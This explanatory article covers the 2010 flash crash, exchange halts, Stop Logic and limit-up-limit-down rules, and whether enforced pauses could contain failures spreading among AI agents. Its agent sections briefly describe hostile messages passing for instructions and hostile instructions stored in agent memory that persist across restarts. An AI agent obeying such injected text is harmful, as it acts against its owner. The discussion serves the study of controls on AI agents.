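# Trading halts and circuit breakers after flash crashes, and whether pausing AI agents could stop fast-spreading failures

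## What are flash crashes, trading halts and AI agent ecosystems?

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock trading, reported in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered about as quickly.

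Exchanges respond to such falls with trading halts. Many halts are triggered by a circuit breaker, a preset rule that stops or restricts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The term also refers to a software pattern that cuts off calls to a failing service and to a method of training AI models to break off harmful output, but these are separate subjects. Some AI researchers now suggest similar stops for AI agents, which can also affect each other faster than people can follow.

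### How a large sale moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock: a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy or sell, and of how many shares they want to trade at each price. Suppose the cheapest seller asks $10.01 and the offers to buy, called bids, look like this:

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Market makers' share of these | Left if market makers withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
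| $10.00 | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| $9.99 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| $9.95 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| $9.80 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| $9.00 | 700 | 0 | 700 |

Someone now sells 1,000 shares at whatever price the bids allow. The exchange matches the sale with the highest bids first: 300 shares at $10.00, 500 at $9.99 and the last 200 at $9.95. The price drops 0.5%, and the seller collects $9,985. Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, and this book has plenty of it.

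Most of the bids near the top come from market makers, firms that post prices to buy and to sell all day and profit from the gap between them. The gap here is one cent. A market maker who buys 100 shares at $10.00 and resells them at $10.01 earns $1, but if the price slips to $9.95 before the resale, the firm loses $5. When prices start to move quickly, it is sensible for each firm to cancel its bids and wait.

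If they all do so, the first 300 shares of the same 1,000-share order use up the bids between $10.00 and $9.80, and the remaining 700 sell at the next bid, $9.00. The price has fallen by 10%, the seller collects about $9,275, and the book is empty. Nothing about the company has changed, so the price can jump back as soon as the bids return. A flash crash differs in this way from a fall that follows bad news, where the lower price is the right one.

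A fall in price can also trigger more selling. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. A stop at $9.50 would not have triggered in the first case, but in the second it would have sent another sell order into a book with no bids left. CFTC and SEC staff investigated whether chains of such orders had deepened the falls in some stocks in 2010.

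In their final report on the 2010 crash, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the two agencies warned that high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are swinging. Part of the reason is that high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, hold positions only briefly. According to *The Flash Crash*, a study of futures market trading records, these firms traded in large volume on 6 May 2010 but kept their inventories small, as they had on the three previous days. A firm that quickly resells what it buys adds a lot to volume but does little to absorb a large one-sided sale.

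### How futures and stocks move together

A stock-index future is a contract on the later value of a stock index, such as the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large US companies. The E-mini S&P 500, one such contract, traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, was central to the 2010 crash. Futures let investors buy or sell the whole market quickly with little money up front. In October 1987, some professional investors could take a position equal to $130,000 of stock with a down payment of $7,500.

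The price of the future and the prices of the stocks rarely stay apart for long, because traders profit from closing the gap. If the future drops to 1,090 while the stocks in the index still add up to 1,100, a trader can buy the future, sell the stocks and keep the ten-point difference when the prices converge. This trade, called index arbitrage, supports the price of the future and pushes down the stocks, so selling that begins in the Chicago futures market soon spreads to the New York stock market. Selling spread this way in 2010, after a program set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion into a market where "liquidity was drying up", as CFTC commissioner Chilton put it in *Crash Cart* (2010).

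### The crash of 1987 and the first market-wide halts

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. President Reagan gave a commission 60 days to explain the 1987 crash. This was the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, the financier Nicholas Brady.

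The commission traced the start of the fall to ordinary bad news, a large trade deficit and a tax bill that hurt takeover stocks. It blamed mechanical selling for turning the fall into a rout. Some large institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling more as the market falls, and they sold without regard to price. On the Monday, three of these institutions sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other investors saw the selling coming and sold ahead of it. Only about 3% of all US shares changed hands over four trading days, yet the market lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Each institution had assumed it would be able to sell, which the commission called an "illusion of liquidity". The market could have absorbed the sales of any one institution, but not of all of them at once.

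Some trading did stop that week, but the halts were unplanned. The New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged, which made index arbitrage impossible and left stocks and futures to fall separately. Exchanges suspended individual stocks, options and futures at different times. Rumours spread that some clearinghouses, which guarantee payment between buyers and sellers, might fail, and some market makers cut back for fear of not being paid. The commission concluded that markets would halt in a crisis one way or another, and that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

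The commission expected a planned halt to give firms a "time-out" to settle their debts and make sure that everyone was solvent. Traders would have time to think, and exchanges could publicise how many more sellers than buyers there were, which might attract people looking for a bargain. Even if it was never triggered, the rule might help by making large investors less likely to assume that they could always sell. The commission acknowledged the main objection, that a halt prevents investors from selling when they want to leave. It also insisted that stocks, options and futures were one market, so closing one part alone could unsettle the others.

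By June 1988 the government's working group had agreed on coordinated circuit breakers. Gould (1988), a Treasury official, told Congress that they would allow "cooling-off periods" during extreme falls. The exchanges adopted them that October. A 250-point fall in the Dow, then about 12%, would stop trading in stocks, options and index futures for an hour. A 400-point fall, then about 19%, would stop it for two hours.

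These rules suited the 1987 crash that had produced them. It was not a flash crash, because the crisis lasted days and prices did not recover quickly. The Dow rose by 6% the next day, which made up only about a fifth of Monday's loss. An hour's halt was meant to give people time to make telephone calls and check credit lines. The first halt came only on 27 October 1997, under revised thresholds, and lasted half an hour. Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) later asked participants about it and learned that most traders had simply waited for trading to resume. This was a weak test of whether traders would use a halt to make checks, because the Dow was down by just 4.5% and the markets were working normally, so there was little to check.

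### Kinds of stop

Halting everything is only one option, and exchanges have developed several narrower ones.

| Kind of stop | What it does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all stocks after a large fall in an index | Nothing on the exchanges it covers |
| Single-stock pause | Stops one stock, often for a few minutes | All other stocks |
| Price band | Rejects orders outside a set range of prices | Trading inside the range |
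| Kill switch | Cuts off one firm or one system | Everyone else's trading |
| Deliberate delay | Slows the handling of orders | Trading, at a slower pace |

Current US rules combine some of these. For instance, limit-up-limit-down sets a moving price band around each stock and pauses trading in that stock if its price stays at the edge of the band.

IOSCO's *Mechanisms Used by Trading Venues to Manage Extreme Volatility* (2018), a report by the international body of securities regulators, distinguishes halts, which react to a price move that has already happened, from bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices. It also lists the problems these controls are meant to limit: orders entered by mistake or sent by a faulty program, large orders that empty the order book, and feedback loops in which falling prices set off more selling. A pause gives the sender of a mistaken order a chance to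 withdraw it and gives new buyers time to refill an empty book. Its effect on a feedback loop depends on whether trading programs resume selling when the market reopens.

The stops also differ in how much someone must know before using them. To use a kill switch, someone must first work out which firm or program is at fault. A market-wide halt only requires a number to cross a set threshold, but it stops everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. A stop that covers only one venue may send trading elsewhere. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had a "go slow" mechanism, a deliberate delay meant to let more buyers arrive. Some people told CFTC and SEC staff that they thought it had rebuilt demand, while others thought it had driven orders to exchanges with even fewer bids.

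### AI agents and agent ecosystems

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, with little or no human approval of each step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. They call two agents linked if one can affect what the other does or knows. The link can be a message or just a shared file. Traders affect each other in much the same way through prices, even if they never speak.

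An agent ecosystem consists of many AI agents, often run by different owners, that read each other's messages and files or respond to each other's effects on the world. *AgentWorm* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread from agent to agent, describes the ecosystem around OpenClaw, software that lets people run a personal agent. OpenClaw agents read and write in messaging apps, post on Reddit and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and install add-ons from a marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone can publish an add-on there, with an automated malware scan but no required code review. Each agent's model receives its owner's instructions and strangers' messages in a single text, so a hostile message can pass for an instruction.

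Companies were more cautious, at least as of mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connected their agents to each other on purpose, apart from coding tools that hand parts of a job to helper agents. Company agents mostly came into contact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict limits. Consumers were giving their agents far more freedom.

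*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2010 flash crash as a case study of what can go wrong when automated systems react to one another. The paper argues that competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them, who then struggle to step in once a feedback loop starts. It also warns that if a handful of AI models sit behind a vast number of agents, agents that look independent may all react alike, a problem that stock markets share to a lesser degree. Among possible rules, it mentions "enforced pauses in interactions between systems" when behaviour crosses a threshold, and cites the 2010 trading halt as a precedent. It gives this suggestion only a sentence or two and doesn't work out a design.

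Trading halts should carry over easily to systems where one company runs every agent, because the company can stop them all, much as an exchange can stop trading on its own machines. In the open settings that Reid and colleagues describe, no central authority governs the agents, so it is unclear who could order a full pause, which would stop all interaction among a population of agents. There is also no obvious counterpart to the price, a single number that everyone can watch.

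The larger difference between halting a market and pausing AI agents may be what has to happen during the pause. After a flash crash, nobody has to find the program that started it. It can be enough for buyers to notice that a $10 stock is selling for $9 and come back. But if a hostile instruction is stored in the memory of a thousand agents, it will still be there when they restart unless someone has found and removed it. A halt only gives people time to act, so the case for pausing AI agents depends on what has to be done in that time, and by whom.

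## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what did the five-second pause do?

Before the crash, fears of a government default in Europe had helped push the Dow down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m., and traders had been withdrawing bids for hours. CFTC and SEC staff reconstructed the rest of the afternoon in their final report of 30 September 2010. According to FOW's summary of the findings, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market shrank from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon.

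### The fall in the futures market

At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It apparently wanted to protect its stock holdings against a further fall. The firm had made a trade at least this large within the previous year, but people had handled part of it and it had taken five hours. This time the program handled the whole trade in about 20 minutes.

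The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The rule treated volume as a sign of liquidity, but rapid reselling can inflate volume. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is 1,800. If reselling among the same traders then raises the volume to 60,000 a minute, the target rises to 5,400, even though no new buyers have arrived.

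High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their risk, adding to the pressure from the program. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume, and the program sped up in response. Index arbitrageurs also bought futures while selling stocks or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a single stock. Both the E-mini and SPY lost about 3%.

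The worst of the crash came just after 2:45. In about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. CFTC and SEC staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, the buy orders left in the E-mini came to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) analysed the trading records in *The Flash Crash*. From 2:32 to 2:45, investors reducing their positions for the day sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000, so other traders had to take the remaining 30,000. The paper identified 16 high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000. Together the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the 30,000 went to other traders,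 who could probably hold more because they were selling stocks at the same time. The futures market could therefore absorb the sale only if traders passed the selling on to the stock market in New York or the price fell until new buyers appeared.

### How Stop Logic worked

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds, using a mechanism the exchange calls Stop Logic. The exchange originally built it for contracts with distant expiry dates, which hardly anyone trades at night.

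Unlike most circuit breakers, Stop Logic responds to a fall before it happens. When a trade would set off waiting stop-loss orders, the exchange's computer checks how far the resulting chain of sales would move the price. If the price would move more than six points, roughly 0.5% of the E-mini's price that day, the computer pauses trading before those sales happen. A series of smaller falls doesn't trigger a pause, however large the total, which is why the contract could lose about 5% in a few minutes without one.

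The exchange had other safeguards, according to the preliminary report by CFTC and SEC staff. Its system rejected any order priced more than 12 points from the last trade or larger than 2,000 contracts. These limits catch typing errors, but they did not block a program that sold its contracts gradually.

During the five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The market then reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day, in which the computer gathers the waiting orders and sets one opening price. In continuous trading, a firm that posts a bid during a plunge risks having a faster trader sell to it just before the price drops again. An auction reduces that risk because everyone trades at the same time and price. The Brady Commission had imagined people using a halt to telephone clients or check credit lines. Five seconds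 was far too short for that, but it gave trading programs plenty of time to send new bids.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The E-mini's price steadied and began to rise, and SPY soon followed. In an earlier version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that the E-mini had dropped 5.1% since 2:32 and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The big seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, while the price was rising, and sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. Buyers had returned, and they absorbed this larger part of the order without the price falling further, so the order's size cannot explain the crash by itself.

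### The second crisis, in individual stocks

While the futures recovered, some stocks and funds kept falling. Many trading firms use programs that shut down automatically when prices move too far, and their staff now had to decide whether to restart them. Staff later told regulators they had worried that the prices on their screens might be wrong. They also worried that the exchanges might cancel some trades afterwards, which could leave a firm that had bought a stock and resold it with only one of the two trades. Because so many prices were falling together, some feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about.

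Some firms resumed trading with wider gaps between their buying and selling prices. Others traded a few stocks by hand or stopped altogether. Dealers that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent many of these orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few bids left. Together, these firms emptied the order books of some securities.

Only stub quotes remained, the absurdly low bids and high offers that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote prices at all times. No one expected to trade at them. But a market order to sell executes at the best price available, even if the only bid left is one cent. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a separate paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Someone also paid almost $100,000 for a share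 of Apple.

More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 prices. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at least 60% away from those prices, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. They did not cancel the trades of investors who had sold at, for example, 40% below the 2:40 price.

About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a stock. One likely reason is that ETF trading was spread over many exchanges, so an order sent to one exchange met only a small share of the bids. CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* summarises a study that measured this fragmentation and found it helped explain the extreme price moves. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca,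 the main listing exchange for almost all ETFs, because it was responding too slowly. CFTC and SEC staff looked into whether this had cut ETFs off from some of their remaining buyers.

Stop-loss orders were also more dangerous in the stock market than in the futures market. Every stop order on the Chicago exchange had a lowest acceptable price, by default three points below the level that triggered it. A stop-loss order on a stock could become an order to sell at any price. The Chicago exchange received no requests to cancel E-mini trades that day, and the price floor may be as much of the reason as the pause.

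### Why the market-wide halt did not trigger

The coordinated halts introduced in 1988 were still in place in 2010, as revised in 1998. The length of a halt depended on how far the Dow had fallen since the previous day's close and on the time of day.

| Fall in the Dow | Before 1:00 p.m. | 1:00 to 2:00 | 2:00 to 2:30 | After 2:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | No halt |
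| 20% | 2 hours | 1 hour | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |
| 30% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

The Dow reached its low at about 2:45 p.m., when it was down about 9%. That was just short of the first threshold for halting trading, a 10% fall, but after 2:30 only a 20% fall would have triggered a halt.

The late-afternoon exemption was a response to 27 October 1997, when the market reopened after its first halt, kept falling and hit the next threshold. That closed it for the day half an hour early, with the Dow down only about 7%. Regulators and exchanges agreed that such a fall had not justified an early close. They raised the thresholds and changed the rules so that the market would normally stay open until its usual closing time after a late fall. The exemption made sense for a slow decline, but it left the last 90 minutes of the day almost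 unprotected against a fast one.

Until the end of 2007, the Chicago exchange temporarily barred E-mini trades more than about 5% below a reference level. It dropped this limit in January 2008 to make the rules for different contracts consistent. If the limit had still applied on 6 May, the E-mini would probably have reached it before Stop Logic triggered, and for the next ten minutes trading could have continued only at or above the limit price.

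Neither kind of rule would have addressed the day's strangest trades. A 30-stock index can be down 9% while shares in a company outside it, such as Accenture, sell for a cent.

### What caused the crash?

According to the official explanation, a large, badly timed sale and a thin market together caused the crash. Critics have questioned whether the sale was unusual enough to deserve so much blame. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls it "large but basically unremarkable", since the seller, Waddell & Reed, had made similar trades for decades. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the firm never sent orders that would trade immediately against existing bids. But Menkveld and Yueshen found in the firm's own trading data that half its orders were market orders.

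High-frequency traders were the other early suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders had behaved differently during the crash. Using data from 3 to 5 May, they estimated how the traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved, then checked whether the pattern changed on 6 May. They found no change for high-frequency traders, but they did find one for the slower market makers. In the 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders still made the crash worse by following their normal strategy, which includes buying up or selling into the last few orders at a price just before it moves. This speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but it deepened the fall on 6 May, when the market was already short of bids.

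Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the link between futures and stocks. In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, they argue that arbitrage between the markets broke down at about 2:44:27, so a seller in Chicago could no longer draw on buyers in New York. At the worst point, anyone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, yet the gap stayed open. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the firm lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling into this isolated market, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale.

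This account explains the final plunge better than the start of the slide, because the E-mini had already dropped about 3% by 2:44, while arbitrageurs were still active. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still unknown.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) looked for warning signs in the hours before the crash. Their measure, VPIN, tracks how one-sided trading is across blocks of equal volume. If 7,000 of 10,000 contracts come from sellers pushing the price down and 3,000 from buyers pushing it up, the imbalance is 40%. A run of lopsided blocks suggests that one side is better informed, and market makers who keep trading against that side lose money. Easley and colleagues call such order flow toxic, and they found abnormally high levels of it well before the crash. The big sale began only at 2:32, so it can't have caused the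 earlier readings. They are consistent with a market that was already fragile, but they don't explain why it crashed at the minute it did.

In 2015, five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the charges, his program typically offered 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices slightly above the market. These 2,400 contracts made heavy selling look imminent, and he withdrew them if the market price came near. The authorities alleged that this contributed to the crash.

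Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation by measuring, over 34 trading days, how the E-mini's price moved in the five seconds after the balance of buy and sell orders changed at different levels of the order book. An extra 2,400 sell orders at the levels Sarao used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%), while the E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect was statistically significant only when they included 6 May, as one would expect if Sarao had simply been active on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons. He pleaded guilty to spoofing later in 2016, but the plea did not establish how much his orders had moved the market.

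An average over 34 days does not settle what happened on such an unusual day. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some trading programs might have seen the lopsided order book and withdrawn, and that nobody can now rule this out. They still think the official explanation is sufficient, and the evidence favours their view. The sale, the thin order book and the failure of arbitrage can fit together in one explanation, and Sarao's orders add little to it.

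### Did the pause end the fall?

The timing is the best evidence that the pause stopped the fall. The E-mini had been plunging for more than three minutes, and its price began to recover within seconds of the pause, the only interruption in its trading. CFTC and SEC staff concluded in their final report that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues went further, citing this pause as an example and recommending that exchanges make more use of short automatic pauses followed by an auction.

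There is also a plausible mechanism for the pause's effect. The pause kept a batch of stop-loss orders from executing when the order book was almost empty, and it interrupted the rapid trading among high-frequency firms. It then brought buyers together in an auction when none of them wanted to bid alone. The pause did little to restrain the big seller, as the pace of the seller's later sales shows.

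But this was a single event, and nobody can observe the same crash without the pause. Stop Logic triggers when a few sales are about to move the price a long way, which tends to happen when bids have almost run out. Such a fall is likely to reverse soon even if the pause does nothing. Stop Logic had also triggered several times in autumn 2008, when CFTC and SEC staff saw similar market conditions. Those episodes are an imperfect comparison because a financial crisis was giving investors real reasons to sell.

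Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the recovery had a different trigger, the labelling of late trade reports. Around the start of the crash, reports of some SPY trades began to reach the public data feed later and later, so old prices appeared among current ones. A cautious program that receives contradictory prices may well stop trading. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required these trades to be labelled late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The labels appeared shortly after the five-second pause, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The delays may also have been only a side effect of heavy trading, or the pause may have allowed the reporting to catch up. Aldrich and colleagues describe their idea as preliminary and tenuous, and the official report did not treat data delays as the main factor.

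Their evidence on what the pause failed to do is stronger. Earlier that day, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange had reacted to changes in the E-mini's price within seven or eight milliseconds. After the pause, this reaction disappeared until about 2:55. A gap between the two prices had opened about a minute before the pause, and the pause did not close it. For roughly three minutes, starting shortly after 2:46:30, SPY traded above the futures, by five index points or more at the widest. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrage firms had bought so many futures on the way down that they had reached their risk limits. If so, the market needed new firms with money to spend, and these took minutes to arrive.

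The stock market had no pause of this kind, so it offers a rough comparison. Stocks recovered too, most of them by 3:00, and Accenture went from a cent to almost $40 in about a minute. The rising futures helped them, so this is not an independent test. It does suggest that a security's price can recover from a flash crash without a halt in that security, and that the more important question is how far the price falls first and who sells at the bottom. Stop Logic paused E-mini trading when the price was down about 5%, while the worst-hit stocks fell to a cent without a halt.

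## Which rules followed, and how do they stop trading?

The New York Stock Exchange's "go slow" mechanism worked only on the exchange's own system. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010), which the SEC's chairman gave to Congress five days after the crash, describes how a fall of roughly 1% to 3% within 30 seconds could switch a stock from automated trading to a manual auction. Meanwhile, other exchanges could still trade the stock at lower prices. Over the next three years, regulators and exchanges introduced stops that took effect at every US trading venue at the same time.

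### The single-stock pilot

The first new rule was a pilot programme that the SEC (2010) approved on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. It required every venue to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if the price had risen or fallen by 10% or more in the previous five minutes. If a stock had been trading at $40, a trade at $36 a few minutes later would pause it on every venue, giving new buyers time to arrive.

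At first the pilot covered only the stocks in the S&P 500, but according to the preliminary report by CFTC and SEC staff, just 12 of the 326 securities in which exchanges had cancelled trades were in that index, and most of the others were ETFs. In September the SEC (2010) extended the pilot to some ETFs and to the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies.

The trigger had a more basic weakness, because a trade at a bad price had to happen before the pause could begin. The pilot stopped a stock when its transaction price moved too far, according to the law firm White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*. If the order book was empty below $38, the first trade below $36 might be at one cent. A single mistaken trade could also stop a stock that had plenty of bids. The pilot didn't operate in the first 15 minutes or the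 last 25 minutes of the day, when prices often move most.

### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, which undoes some of the harm that a stop comes too late to prevent. On the evening of 6 May, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. CFTC and SEC staff counted 20,761 cancelled trades, involving shares that would have been worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices.

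Exchange officials settled on the 60% test only as the market closed. They typically used a threshold of 10% to 20% for smaller incidents, so nobody trading during the crash could have known which trades would stand.

Cancelling trades also takes money from people who helped to stop the fall. Schapiro pointed out that those who bought during the plunge had accepted the risk of a meltdown, and lost their reward if the exchanges cancelled their trades. A buyer who expects this has less reason to bid next time. The cancellations rescued some professional sellers, too. Short sales, in which the seller borrows shares and must buy them back later, made up 74% of the cancelled trades at under five cents.

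The September 2010 rules replaced the case-by-case test with fixed thresholds. For stocks in the pilot, exchanges would measure from the price that triggered the pause:

| Price of the stock | Exchanges cancel trades this far beyond the trigger price |
|---|---|
| $25 or less | 10% |
| More than $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| More than $50 | 3% |

For a stock that falls from $40, the trigger price is $36, so exchanges would cancel sales at $34.20 or below and let those between $34.20 and $36 stand. For stocks outside the pilot, the threshold was 10% from the last normal price in events involving five to 20 stocks, and 30% in larger ones. Exchanges would have cancelled many more trades on 6 May with a 30% threshold. In ETFs alone, about 4,300 trades were 30% to 60% below 2:40 prices, and exchanges let them stand under the test used that evening.

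Instinet (2011), a broker, described what happened to a group of ETFs that the pilot did not yet cover. One had opened at $25.32, and no pause interrupted its fall when the price collapsed. The exchanges later cancelled trades made more than 10% below the opening price. Investors got the right result, but for some hours they could not be sure what they owned.

### The ban on stub quotes

In November 2010 the SEC (2010) approved rules against stub quotes, the placeholder bids that had allowed shares to sell for a cent. From 6 December, market makers had to keep their quotes within 8% of the best price in the market for stocks in the pilot, 20% for the same stocks near the opening and close, and 30% for all other listed stocks. A quote could move another 1.5 percentage points away before the market maker had to replace it.

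If the best bid for a pilot stock was $40, a market maker could enter a bid no lower than $36.80 and leave it in place until it was 9.5% below the best bid. That limit was just inside the 10% move that would trigger a pause, so a falling stock would in principle trade against real bids before the pause.

The ban alone could not prevent trades at absurd prices, which required a limit on the trades themselves. The permitted range for bids moved with the market, so if the best bid dropped to $30, a new bid at $27.60 was acceptable. The rule also did not require anyone to bid for enough shares to absorb a large sale.

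### How limit-up-limit-down works

The exchanges proposed such a limit, limit-up-limit-down (LULD), in April 2011. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis* (2012) approved LULD as a pilot on 31 May 2012. The exchanges phased it in from April 2013, starting with the most heavily traded stocks, and it replaced the earlier single-stock pilot. The SEC made LULD permanent in April 2019.

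Unlike the pilot, LULD first blocks trades at prices too far from recent ones, and pauses the stock only if trading gets stuck. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the price limits are based on a reference price, which is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. Each trade counts equally, whatever its size. The first reference price of the day is normally the opening price on the stock's main exchange. A new one replaces it only after at least 30 seconds, and only if the new average differs by at least 1%.

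The band extends an equal distance above and below the reference price:

lower band = reference price × (1 − *p*)

upper band = reference price × (1 + *p*)

The percentage *p* depends on the stock's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, plus exchange-traded products with average daily trading above $2 million. Tier 2 contains almost everything else, including all leveraged funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily moves.

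| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks under $3.

No venue may execute a trade outside the band. Bids below the lower band can still appear on traders' screens, but the shared data feed flags them as non-executable, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*. The ban also covers dealers who match orders privately. FINRA, the regulator of US brokers, gives the example of a firm that holds one customer's order to buy at $10.00 when the lower band is $10.03, then receives another customer's order to sell at the market price. The firm would normally match the two orders, but it can't because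 the trade would be three cents below the band.

A limit state begins when the lowest offer to sell has dropped to the lower band and no one is bidding that much, or when the highest bid has risen to the upper band and no one is offering to sell for that little. Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders at that band. If they don't, the exchange that lists the stock must declare a five-minute pause.

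### One stock, second by second

Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $40. The stock is in Tier 1, so the band runs from $38 to $42. Someone then sends a very large order to sell at any price.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The band is $38.00 to $42.00. |
| 11:00:05 | The order uses up every bid down to $38.00, with 5,000 shares still unsold. The exchange offers them at $38.00. The next bid is $37.50, which is outside the band, so a limit state begins. |
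| 11:00:20 | Nobody has bought the remaining shares. The listing exchange pauses the stock on all venues. |
| 11:00:20 to 11:05:20 | Traders enter and cancel orders, but no trades take place. |
| 11:05:20 | The stock reopens in an auction at $39.00. |
| Afterwards | The auction price becomes the new reference price, and the band is $37.05 to $40.95. |

The exchange sets the auction price by adding up the orders. Suppose buyers will pay $39.20 or more for 4,000 shares, and $39.00 for another 3,000. At $39.20, the seller could sell only 4,000 of its 5,000 shares. At $39.00 it could sell all 5,000, so the exchange picks that price and every trade in the auction happens at $39.00. The seller gets more than the $37.50 available five minutes earlier.

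If buyers had taken the 5,000 shares at $38.00 before 11:00:20, trading would have continued without a pause. Most limit states end without one. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, and about one in nine led to a pause. Most of the 10,763 pauses were in ordinary Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more.

Sometimes trading stops without a limit state. Suppose the lower band is $38.00, the best bid for the stock is $37.50 and the lowest offer is $39.00. The bid is outside the band, but no seller is offering the stock at $38.00. The LULD Plan calls this a straddle state. It doesn't lead to an automatic pause, because a wide gap between bids and offers may only mean that few people are quoting. The listing exchange may still pause the stock if its staff think trading has broken down.

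The band limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far. Suppose the $40 stock drops steadily by 40 cents a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average is then about $1.00 above the current price, and the 1% rule for updating can leave the reference price another 40 cents behind. So the price is never more than about $1.40 below the reference price, while the lower band is at least $1.60 below it. After 20 minutes the stock has lost a fifth of its value without touching the band. This is partly deliberate, since a company's value can really fall by a fifth in a morning, but it means the band would also let a slow-moving error through.

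### How trading starts again

A pause helps only if the market reopens at a sensible price. Under the original LULD rules, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not held its reopening auction, so some stocks could restart without a reliable price or a band around it.

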